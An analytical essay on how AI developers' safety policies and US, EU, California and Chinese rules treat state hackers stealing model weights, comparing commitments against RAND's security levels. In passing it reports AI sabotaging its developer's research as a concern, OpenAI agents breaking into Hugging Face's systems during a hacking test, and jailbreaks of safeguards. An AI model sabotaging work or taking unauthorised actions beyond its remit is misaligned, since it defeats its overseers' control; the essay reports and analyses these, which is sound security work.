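Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and release a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The definition no longer mentions states, although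 Iran or North Korea could easily pay for a program of that size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario.

At this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and only recommends stronger ones, for the whole industry. Its security commitment could therefore still exclude a Russian, Iranian or North Korean program that specifically targeted the company, even after a model became useful to state weapons scientists, the situation CBRN-4 was meant to identify.

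### The insider exclusion and the dispute about it

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The standard still covers basic insiders, who have no standing access and can't request temporary access.

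Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons danger at this level requires large numbers of people to have a model without safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (talking the model out of its safeguards) than through theft, and the few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. Second, the policy also required ASL-3 security for a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and the worry in that case was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work.

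The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but that depends on how well it protects against jailbreaks, and a leak would be much harder to undo.

The change matters because a state doesn't need a top intelligence service to compromise an insider. An engineer whose relatives Iran has threatened is a state-compromised insider, and an OC3 attacker could easily carry out that kind of extortion. North Korea's hired workers are harder to classify. One who gets a remote job with no way to reach the weights is a basic insider, whom the standard covers, but also works for a government, which the standard excludes. The policy doesn't specify which classification takes priority. The earlier wording would probably have covered an ordinary North Korean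 programmer, since few of them are highly sophisticated.

In a later online exchange, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting the standard because of the cloud companies whose machines run Claude. Executives and data-centre managers at those companies may be able to get at the weights, and some have a motive because their employers compete with Anthropic. The critic said that if Anthropic counts these people as sophisticated insiders, the standard does not cover attacks by perhaps hundreds of people outside the company, which nobody would guess from reading it. Otherwise the standard does cover them, and the critic doubted that Anthropic could stop them.

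An Anthropic employee replied that partners' staff who have physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, are in scope. The employee had the impression that the company is highly protected against them and is broadly keeping to the letter and spirit of the standard. But they said the decision was someone else's and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They also said that a theft by an excluded attacker would still be a security incident. The critic remained doubtful, but accepted that perhaps only tens of outsiders have authorised access.

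The published text supports the employee's view of who is in scope. The policy requires Anthropic to document how its protections work on partners' systems, and Anthropic lists the controls it expects from partners, including protection against insider threats and approval by more than one person. Neither side produced public evidence on whether those controls would stop a determined data-centre manager.

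A later incident shows that Anthropic's suppliers can be a weak point. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the report by the security blog rud.is.

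### Company plans and industry recommendations in 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is a larger change than the one concerning insiders. Protection against targeted state attacks moved from the company's own future commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that one company can't make the world safe by stopping AI development on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

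The Anthropic policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the two most relevant thresholds, novel weapons and automated research. For automated research, it adds that developers should calibrate their security to "the strongest plausible threat actors" outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, so the required level of security depends on which states are outside it and would change if China joined.

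This is a better guide to placing states than the ASL-3 wording, because it depends on an attacker's strength and not only on whether the attacker has singled out the company. But Anthropic doesn't explain how to decide which attackers are "plausible", or whether the word refers to their ability, their intent or both.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it weakens future security commitments without lowering any existing protection, and that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to promise less. They report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said standards such as RAND's SL5 were not currently possible.

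At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic does commit to "moonshot" security research projects to find unusual ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. By April 2026, it said it had launched them.

### The August 2026 risk report

The policy now also requires regular risk reports. The report of 14 August 2026, which covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July, has an appendix on weight security. According to rud.is's account of it, ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard for stopping them.

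In version 2.2, from 2025, Anthropic argued that it did not need to stop targeted state attacks because the thieves would gain little from the model. In 2026, it said that nobody could stop the most advanced ones. The first argument depends on what each state would do with the weights, while the second depends on how well each state can hack. If a model were useful to North Korean weapons scientists, the first argument would fail but the second would be unaffected.

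The earlier argument, which relied on tests to show that the model would not help a state much, has become weaker. By August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

The report also leaves a gap between its two descriptions. A state that targets Anthropic with stolen passwords and patient deception, as North Korea did with the maintainer of axios, is not using a novel chain of zero-days, but it isn't a criminal gang or a corporate spy either. Version 2.2 would put such a state out of scope, while the August wording does not clearly place it anywhere. Much of the known activity of Iran and North Korea fits this pattern.

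Anthropic expects defence to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. It also expects the motive for theft to grow, since stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it checks customers more carefully and makes models harder to copy through their answers. That applies to the Russian and North Korean groups that now use AI models through ordinary accounts, as well as to the Chinese companies accused of distillation.

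The appendix lists ten controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls would work against a state.

### The research threshold that Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and AI itself plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic said it based this judgment on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

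At this threshold, the Anthropic policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the developer's products or stolen weights. The policy does not say which states are top-tier. Whichever they are, Anthropic was at least one level short of the recommendation, according to the security reviews reported in December.

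The recommendation may also set too low a standard for its own instruction to calibrate to the strongest plausible attacker. RAND designed SL4 against OC4 operations, but a top-tier state can mount OC5 ones. Given the earlier placements, SL4 would match the most demanding operations that Iran and North Korea can plausibly run, but it could fall short against Russia and probably would against China. If the instruction does require more than SL4, "roughly" would have to include a higher standard. Version 2.2 was more explicit about this, since it treated ASL-4 as a minimum for a similar threshold and stated that a higher standard might be necessary.

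Under that older version, reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to secure against state-level theft, unless it used a clause that let it lower its safeguards when a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.4 only recommends this security, but it can become binding in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its work until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make the argument, it must match their overall protection. The November statement was about future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

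Anthropic had not rewritten these terms when it made the statement. As of 13 November 2026, the latest version on its public list of policy versions was still 3.4.

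## How other developers and regulators treat state attackers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists eleven companies besides Anthropic that have published safety policies with a similar purpose: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

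The policies differ in how clearly they identify the attackers each company is trying to stop. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels, while Microsoft, xAI and G42 have described attackers in words. OpenAI and Amazon mainly list controls. Meta has promised protection without specifying the attackers.

### Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The level numbers match RAND's, but the company adopts the goals and principles behind them, not the specific measures RAND suggests. A model at level 4 should therefore withstand most standard state operations (OC4), whichever measures the company chooses.

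| What the model can do | Recommended level | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Help less well-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to steal weights as capably as an OC3 group |
| Greatly assist damaging cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders could adapt after a theft |
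| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society has other defences |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | 3 | A thief could progress faster to stronger models, but the weights provide only part of the benefit |
| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more dangerous models |

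Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition. It builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reports that the new level raised the company's standard for misuse risks.

Level 2+ addresses attackers who sound much like RAND's OC3, which SL3 should stop. Level 3 seems to differ in the strength of its defence, since it adds controls that keep anyone from reaching the weights alone and make it harder to copy data out. Level 2+ may also include exercises that simulate APT groups, so the company can test itself against state hackers without committing to stop them.

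For weapons, Google DeepMind assumes that the actors who would benefit most from a stolen model are not the ones who could steal it. North Korea may be an exception. It can run OC3 operations and probably OC4 ones, but the framework doesn't make clear whether a poor state with its own weapons scientists counts as a "low to medium resourced" actor. If it does, North Korea is both able to steal a model and likely to benefit from it. The possibility of resale also weakens Google DeepMind's argument, as it does Anthropic's.

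The argument about cyberattacks has a different weakness. The framework accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it relies on automated defence and "social adaptation" after a theft and concludes that higher security is probably not worthwhile. Defenders can respond to a theft only if they find out about it, and they might not. Software companies might still improve their defences because similar models were publicly available, whether or not anyone noticed the theft.

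RAND's levels have one advantage over Anthropic's wording because they depend on an operation's resources rather than on who is behind it. If North Korea used the methods of the Bybit theft against a developer, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would exclude the attack. Google DeepMind's level 3 would cover it, because a professional criminal team could have carried it out. At level 2+, the attack would face the same defences as a criminal one, but its stated goal covers only non-state outsiders.

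Level 4, like RAND's SL4, leaves out OC5 operations. The reason given for Level 4 also implies ranking states by computing power, since a thief would need a lot of it to build stronger models with a stolen automated AI researcher. By that measure, China is a greater concern than Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have far fewer advanced chips.

For models that greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, while Google DeepMind recommends level 3 until a model can replace whole research teams. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from models combined with other tools and ways of working, so stolen weights alone would be less useful. That seems reasonable if the thief has no such tools, but less so if it has its own research software or steals the developer's along with the weights.

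These levels are conditional. Google DeepMind can accept a lower one if it matches the security that other developers apply to similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every leading developer stayed at level 2, each could justify doing so by citing the others' security.

### OpenAI's controls without a named attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries" and does not divide them into tiers. Its requirements for any model with "High" capability include giving staff only the access their jobs require, having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and having a team watch for incidents around the clock. OpenAI also vets suppliers and software libraries, which is directly relevant to North Korea's attack on axios.

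The framework aligns these practices with general information security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which a company can meet without showing that it could stop a state attacker. OpenAI may well have a more specific view in private, since the framework requires it to keep detailed models of who might attack and how. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treats Iran differently from Russia in those models.

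A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It adds that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, can require more than one person to approve access to them, and by default restricts what can leave the systems that run its models. A separate entry on insider threats covers screening and monitoring of staff and contractors, but the security section does not mention state attackers or RAND's levels.

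OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to a hacking test during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework two weeks later, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking capability.

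That designation makes the missing attacker more important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Iran and North Korea have less access to zero-days than China, so they would have a clear use for a model like that.

OpenAI says it has to guard against two routes to severe harm from Astra: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Theft could be a version of the first, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for that route would do little about a stolen copy, because they mostly depend on OpenAI running the model. In one set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

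OpenAI did strengthen its internal security. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release on 3 September, mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training. Both should make theft harder. The overview describes them as steps to secure the company's own development and use of such models, but doesn't specify an attacker they should defeat. The 2025 framework has a detailed list of security practices for High models, but no matching list for Critical ones.

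OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both adjust their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind may simply match other developers' safeguards, but OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42

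On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, Meta considers both state and non-state actors when assessing how people might use a model to cause a catastrophe. This assessment covers misuse and does not in itself commit Meta to protecting its models from theft by states. In the earlier framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but did not specify which attackers might still succeed.

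Microsoft has been more specific. Its first framework, also from February 2025, required models rated high-risk to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's description of SL3. Microsoft promised the strongest safeguards for critical-risk models, but acknowledged that security practices still had to mature before they could protect such models. The February 2026 update, *Frontier Governance Framework*, still focuses on high-impact capabilities and is part of a wider programme for all the company's models.

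xAI, which makes the Grok models, drew the line most plainly. Its August 2025 framework claimed security sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This leaves out every government, although a state operation with only criminal-level resources would presumably meet the same defences. Amazon's framework of February 2025 commits the company to measures against unauthorised access to weights once a model crosses a critical threshold, and describes its security controls at length without setting an attacker tier.

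G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, set the most ambitious written standard. The higher security levels in its February 2025 framework should resist even concerted, state-supported theft attempts. The wording does not distinguish between Iran and China, and it gives little indication of whether G42 could achieve such protection.

The table sorts the policies by approach. Classifications based on wording from 2025 are less certain, particularly for Meta and Microsoft, which have since issued new versions of their policies.

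| Developer and version | Approach | Whom security should stop | What this implies for a targeted operation by Russia, Iran or North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | Named RAND levels | Insiders and non-state groups at 2+; OC3 at level 3; most of OC4 at level 4 | Outside the goal at 2+. Level 4 covers most plausible Iranian and North Korean operations, but not Russian ones at OC5 |
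| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, and governance framework, May 2026 | List of controls | External and internal adversaries | No commitment either way |
| Meta, February 2025 wording, replaced April 2026 | Silent on the attacker | Not specified | No commitment either way |
| Microsoft, February 2025 wording, updated February 2026 | Description of the attacker | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Outside the stated goal for high-risk models |
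| Amazon, February 2025 | List of controls | Anyone without authorised access | No commitment against a particular tier |
| xAI, August 2025 | Description of the attacker | A motivated non-state actor | Outside the stated goal |
| G42, February 2025 | Description of the attacker | State-supported thieves at the more demanding levels | Covered at those levels, with no distinction between the three states |

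Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI names Russia, Iran, North Korea or China as an attacker. Google DeepMind separates weaker from stronger operations only because it uses RAND's scale. The other companies usually separate governments from all other attackers, or make no distinction.

### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

The vagueness extends well beyond security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

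Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to unsolved technical problems, because some competitor has already made the stronger commitment.

The study counts protection against weight theft as a "containment measure", which falls under risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the best practices combined would reach 54 percent. These figures also cover safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so they are only a rough guide to security. The study did not test anyone's defences, so a company could score well with a detailed policy that it ignored, or badly with excellent security and a brief policy.

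Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "as appropriate" let companies postpone important decisions, and that companies often promised to develop protections without describing them. They also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Google DeepMind's later clause about matching other developers could have the same effect.

The scores predate the 2026 versions of the policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so the ranking may have changed. The criticism of vague wording still applies to several of the policies in the table. A promise of "appropriate" security could mean protection against a criminal gang or against the SVR, so nobody outside the company could show that the promise had been broken.

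### The European code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can sign the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a "security goal" specifying which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the models' current and expected capabilities.

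States can be included only under the last of the three categories, which leaves room for argument. A developer could claim that it does not expect Iran to target it, or that it expects an attack but can't yet stop one. The second claim fits the Code badly, because under the Code a company identifies the attackers it expects before it reports what protection it has achieved. On a plain reading, a leading US developer should find it difficult to leave out Russia or North Korea, given both countries' record of breaking into technology companies.

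A March 2025 draft used RAND's security levels, with SL3 as the minimum and SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. The final text dropped the levels, which gives companies more freedom but makes their goals harder to compare. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since stealing the weaker model would add little risk.

The public may not see the goals in full. OpenAI describes its governance framework as a public summary of the document that the Code requires, so the full document could name attackers that the summary leaves out. Regulators in Brussels may therefore know more than users do about how a company treats state attackers.

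California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". External parties include every state and criminal, so the law covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it doesn't require developers to be able to stop any of them.

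Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less. If criminals stole xAI's weights, a prosecutor could cite the company's claim that its security is sufficient against non-state actors. A company that had promised only appropriate controls could argue that its controls were appropriate and the thieves unusually skilled. SB 53 would probably encourage clearer commitments if it required companies to name an attacker tier, as the Code's security goal comes close to doing.

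The two sets of rules also differ on when a company must report a theft. Under SB 53, a company must report weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a Russian intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for espionage, the theft might never meet that condition. The European Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself and gives the company five days to make an initial report, though both rules depend on the developer noticing the theft.

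### US federal provisions

The clearest federal attempt to treat weights differently by country was a rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, and companies could expect a refusal for exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other countries. In May, before most of the requirements took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have governed what companies could send abroad, so it would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights.

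The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. A separate passage called for data centres used for sensitive government work to withstand the most determined and capable states. That standard separates leading states from lesser ones and suggests OC5 in RAND's terms. But it applies only to government work, so a developer could meet it for a classified system and keep another copy of the same weights in an ordinary data centre.

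The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and insider threats. The department can write those standards into its contracts, which gives it influence over any developer that wants its business.

Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* want the government to do more than set standards. The paper's interviews and workshop produced a ranking in which the most important task was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper argues that states pose threats no AI company can handle alone, and that public money should pay for protections companies can't justify commercially. It discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from several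 of the recommendations. An independent review checked the paper for that bias.

To deter attackers, the government would have to distinguish between countries in a way that company policies do not. A threat of new sanctions might worry a Chinese company with customers abroad, but it would have less effect on North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions and steals partly to get around them.

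| Public rule | Attackers it mentions | What it requires against Russia, Iran or North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Inclusion in the security goal if the company expects them to attack |
| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Internal or external parties | A published account of protections, with no minimum strength |
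| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Hackers and insiders; the most capable states for sensitive government data centres | Government help for developers, and top-level protection for some government systems |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2025 | Insiders and thieves, among other risks | Security standards for AI that the Defense Department buys |

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also treats model theft as a risk. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The first version warns that attackers could steal or alter a model's parameters, and describes the result mainly as a loss of intellectual property and business secrets.

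It does not sort attackers into tiers or identify a foreign state as the most dangerous. A Chinese developer applying RAND's scale would probably put the United States at the top and might not regard Russia, Iran or North Korea as its main concern.

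## Whether all states belong in one category

Most developers' policies treat governments as a single kind of attacker, and so do many people who advise on AI security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways for the United States to make developers more secure, and credited only the strictest, legally binding standards, with defending against "nation-state threats". Their study comes from RAND, which a year earlier had published a scale that separates standard state operations from top-priority ones.

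The arguments for putting all states in one category are reasonable and each is partly true, but they support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. A defence that stops the strongest state should stop the weaker ones too. During an attack, the victim rarely knows which state is responsible. Most of the necessary controls are the same for all states, and a state that can't steal a model might get it from one that can.

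### Stopping the strongest state

On RAND's scale, the first claim is true by definition, because each tier of attacker can do everything the lower tiers can. RAND's benchmark for each security level also includes all the controls from the levels below. Even North Korea's unusual skill at getting its workers hired would not help it much against SL5, which requires supervision of everyone with access to the weights.

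However, no developer has such a defence, and RAND expected in 2024 that building one would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design that divides a facility into separate zones and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. This design would protect trained models while they run, but the machines that train new models would need separate protection.

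A company that aims only to stop the strongest state may therefore spend years unable to stop either that state or weaker ones. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how far developers are from SL5 now.

### The December 2026 reports on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what a company needs against a highly capable state such as China.

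Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. She said they "could do a lot more" and should be required to (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account.

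Anthropic's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the company's security is better than the reviews suggest. Outside reviewers can't credit controls that a company keeps secret, and they can't see where a published control fails in practice, so they could underrate or overrate its security. Anthropic had also said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The disagreement therefore seems to be about whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it, not whether it is close to SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

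Some public incidents are consistent with these ratings. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). That is far fewer people than the ten professionals RAND describes for OC3. But access to one part of OpenAI does not imply access to its weights. According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the break-in was also part of a bug-hunting programme. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, so the incident partly shows a control working as intended.

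*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two lapses at Anthropic in March 2026 that required no attacker. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the Mythos Preview model early, and the company later exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake.

An older and harsher assessment, published by the consultancy Gladstone AI in April 2025, drew on unusual inside access to the leading companies. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it found that China probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights, through spies and electronic surveillance. If that was right, the strongest attacker had already stolen weights, and better security could only protect newer models and keep copies from everyone else. A company that put all states in one category would find it hard to see that second benefit.

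### Two kinds of state operation against three levels of defence

How much it matters to separate states depends on the developer's security. The table shows what RAND designed each security level to do against standard operations (OC4) and top-priority ones (OC5).

| Defence | Standard operation (OC4) | Top-priority operation (OC5) | Effect of separating states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Not reliably stopped | Not reliably stopped | Changes risk estimates more than defences |
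| SL4 | Mostly stopped | Not reliably stopped | Large: the attacker's tier largely decides the outcome |
| SL5 | Mostly stopped | Mostly stopped, if the defence works as intended | Small |

A developer at SL3 can't count on stopping a targeted OC4 operation by any of these states. Knowing that Iran is weaker than Russia should lower the developer's estimate of Iran's chance of success, but the developer still needs to reach SL4 next. Differences between the states can still affect the order of the work. For example, a company worried about North Korea would improve its identity checks on remote staff early.

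Even at SL3, "state" is too broad a term for the attackers who can get through. Faisal summarizes SL3 as stopping criminals but not governments. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same news, more precisely describes the companies as exposed to advanced espionage by states with substantial resources. SL3 should stop many cheaper government operations, such as Iran's search for industrial equipment that uses default passwords.

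The distinction matters most at SL4. Under the earlier placements, Iran and North Korea can plausibly reach OC4 but not OC5, so a developer at SL4 should be able to stop most of their attempts. It should also be able to stop most Russian and Chinese attempts, except when either government makes the theft a top priority. The developer then has to decide whether those top-priority operations are likely and harmful enough to justify the cost of SL5.

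SL5 defences should stop most operations of both kinds, though some risk would remain. The attacker's identity therefore matters little for the design.

The table assumes that RAND's levels work roughly as intended, which some of its experts doubted. There would be no need to separate states if SL3 were enough to stop every attacker, as a few of the experts believed, or if no defence could seriously slow any state.

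An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the strongest states' choices. Suppose that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea each attack a developer once in a year, independently of one another. Standard operations succeed 60 percent of the time against SL3 and 20 percent against SL4, while top-priority operations succeed 90 percent and 80 percent of the time. Iran and North Korea always use standard operations.

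| How Russia and China attack | Chance that nobody gets the weights at SL3 | Chance that nobody gets the weights at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always use top-priority operations | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Each has a 10% chance of using a top-priority operation, and otherwise uses a standard one | 2% | 35% |

In the second case at SL4, Russia and China each fail 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), while Iran and North Korea each fail 80 percent of the time. The chance that all four fail is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 35 percent.

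The first case is the best argument for a single category. If the strongest states are certain to try their hardest, at least one state almost always gets the weights despite SL4. But SL4 still reduces the average number of states that get a copy from three to two, which matters if Iran or North Korea would use the model in ways that Russia and China would not.

The second case is closer to RAND's account, in which even the most advanced states carry out these operations infrequently. But a government might make an exception for a model that could automate AI research. SL4 is therefore probably most useful for today's models, and less useful for a future model that a major power sees as decisive.

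### How far the controls overlap

Many of the controls that RAND adds at SL4 would help against any state. They include isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing. In confidential computing, the processor protects data even while using it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't simply read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

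Other controls matter more against particular states. The Gladstone report, as War on the Rocks describes it, warned that Chinese components in data centres could provide back doors, and that developers had few alternatives because China dominates the hardware supply chain. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable hold on it. A developer worried only about those three would have less reason to replace Chinese parts, though a state other than China might still exploit a flaw in them. Repeated identity checks are especially useful against North Korea's remote workers, and support for employees with relatives in Iran would make extortion harder.

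RAND deals with a similar problem at OC3, which combines criminal gangs with insiders. It acknowledges that the measures against the two groups only partly overlap, so SL3 includes the measures needed for both. A developer could do the same for states and adopt every control needed against any of them.

Treating all states as one category works once a company can afford all the controls. Until then, it has to choose which to build first. RAND recommends completing one security level before investing heavily in the next, because costs rise steeply, although a company in a hurry may need to start some of the harder work early. A company that knows only that "states" are a threat can't tell whether to begin with hiring, hardware or something else.

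### Slow and uncertain attribution

Investigators sometimes identify an attacker quickly, as the FBI did within days of the Bybit theft, but other cases take far longer. The US government took about four months after the discovery of SolarWinds to formally blame the SVR, and seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack. More than two and a half years passed between the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics and US charges against GRU officers. The Russian hackers had planted false clues pointing to North Korea. Governments may reach a private conclusion much earlier, but a company can't rely on being told.

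AI may make attribution harder. Hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The tool can automate attacks and let users target several organisations at once. If many groups use similar tools, investigators will learn less from the tools about who is behind an attack.

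A developer can still separate strong operations from weak ones. It has to choose its defences before an attack, when there is nothing to attribute. Using RAND's tiers, it can plan to stop attacks by 100 people with $10 million without knowing who will launch them. Knowing about particular countries helps it estimate how common such attacks will be.

Putting all states in one category doesn't avoid the problem of uncertain attribution either. A company that promises to stop criminals but not governments still has to tell the two apart to know whether an attack was one it had promised to stop. That can be harder than comparing the size of two operations, because states hire contractors and tolerate criminals who work for them part of the time. Uncertain attribution is a better argument for classifying operations than for grouping all governments together.

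Attribution matters more after an attack, when a government needs to know whom to punish.

### Whether weights or access can pass between states

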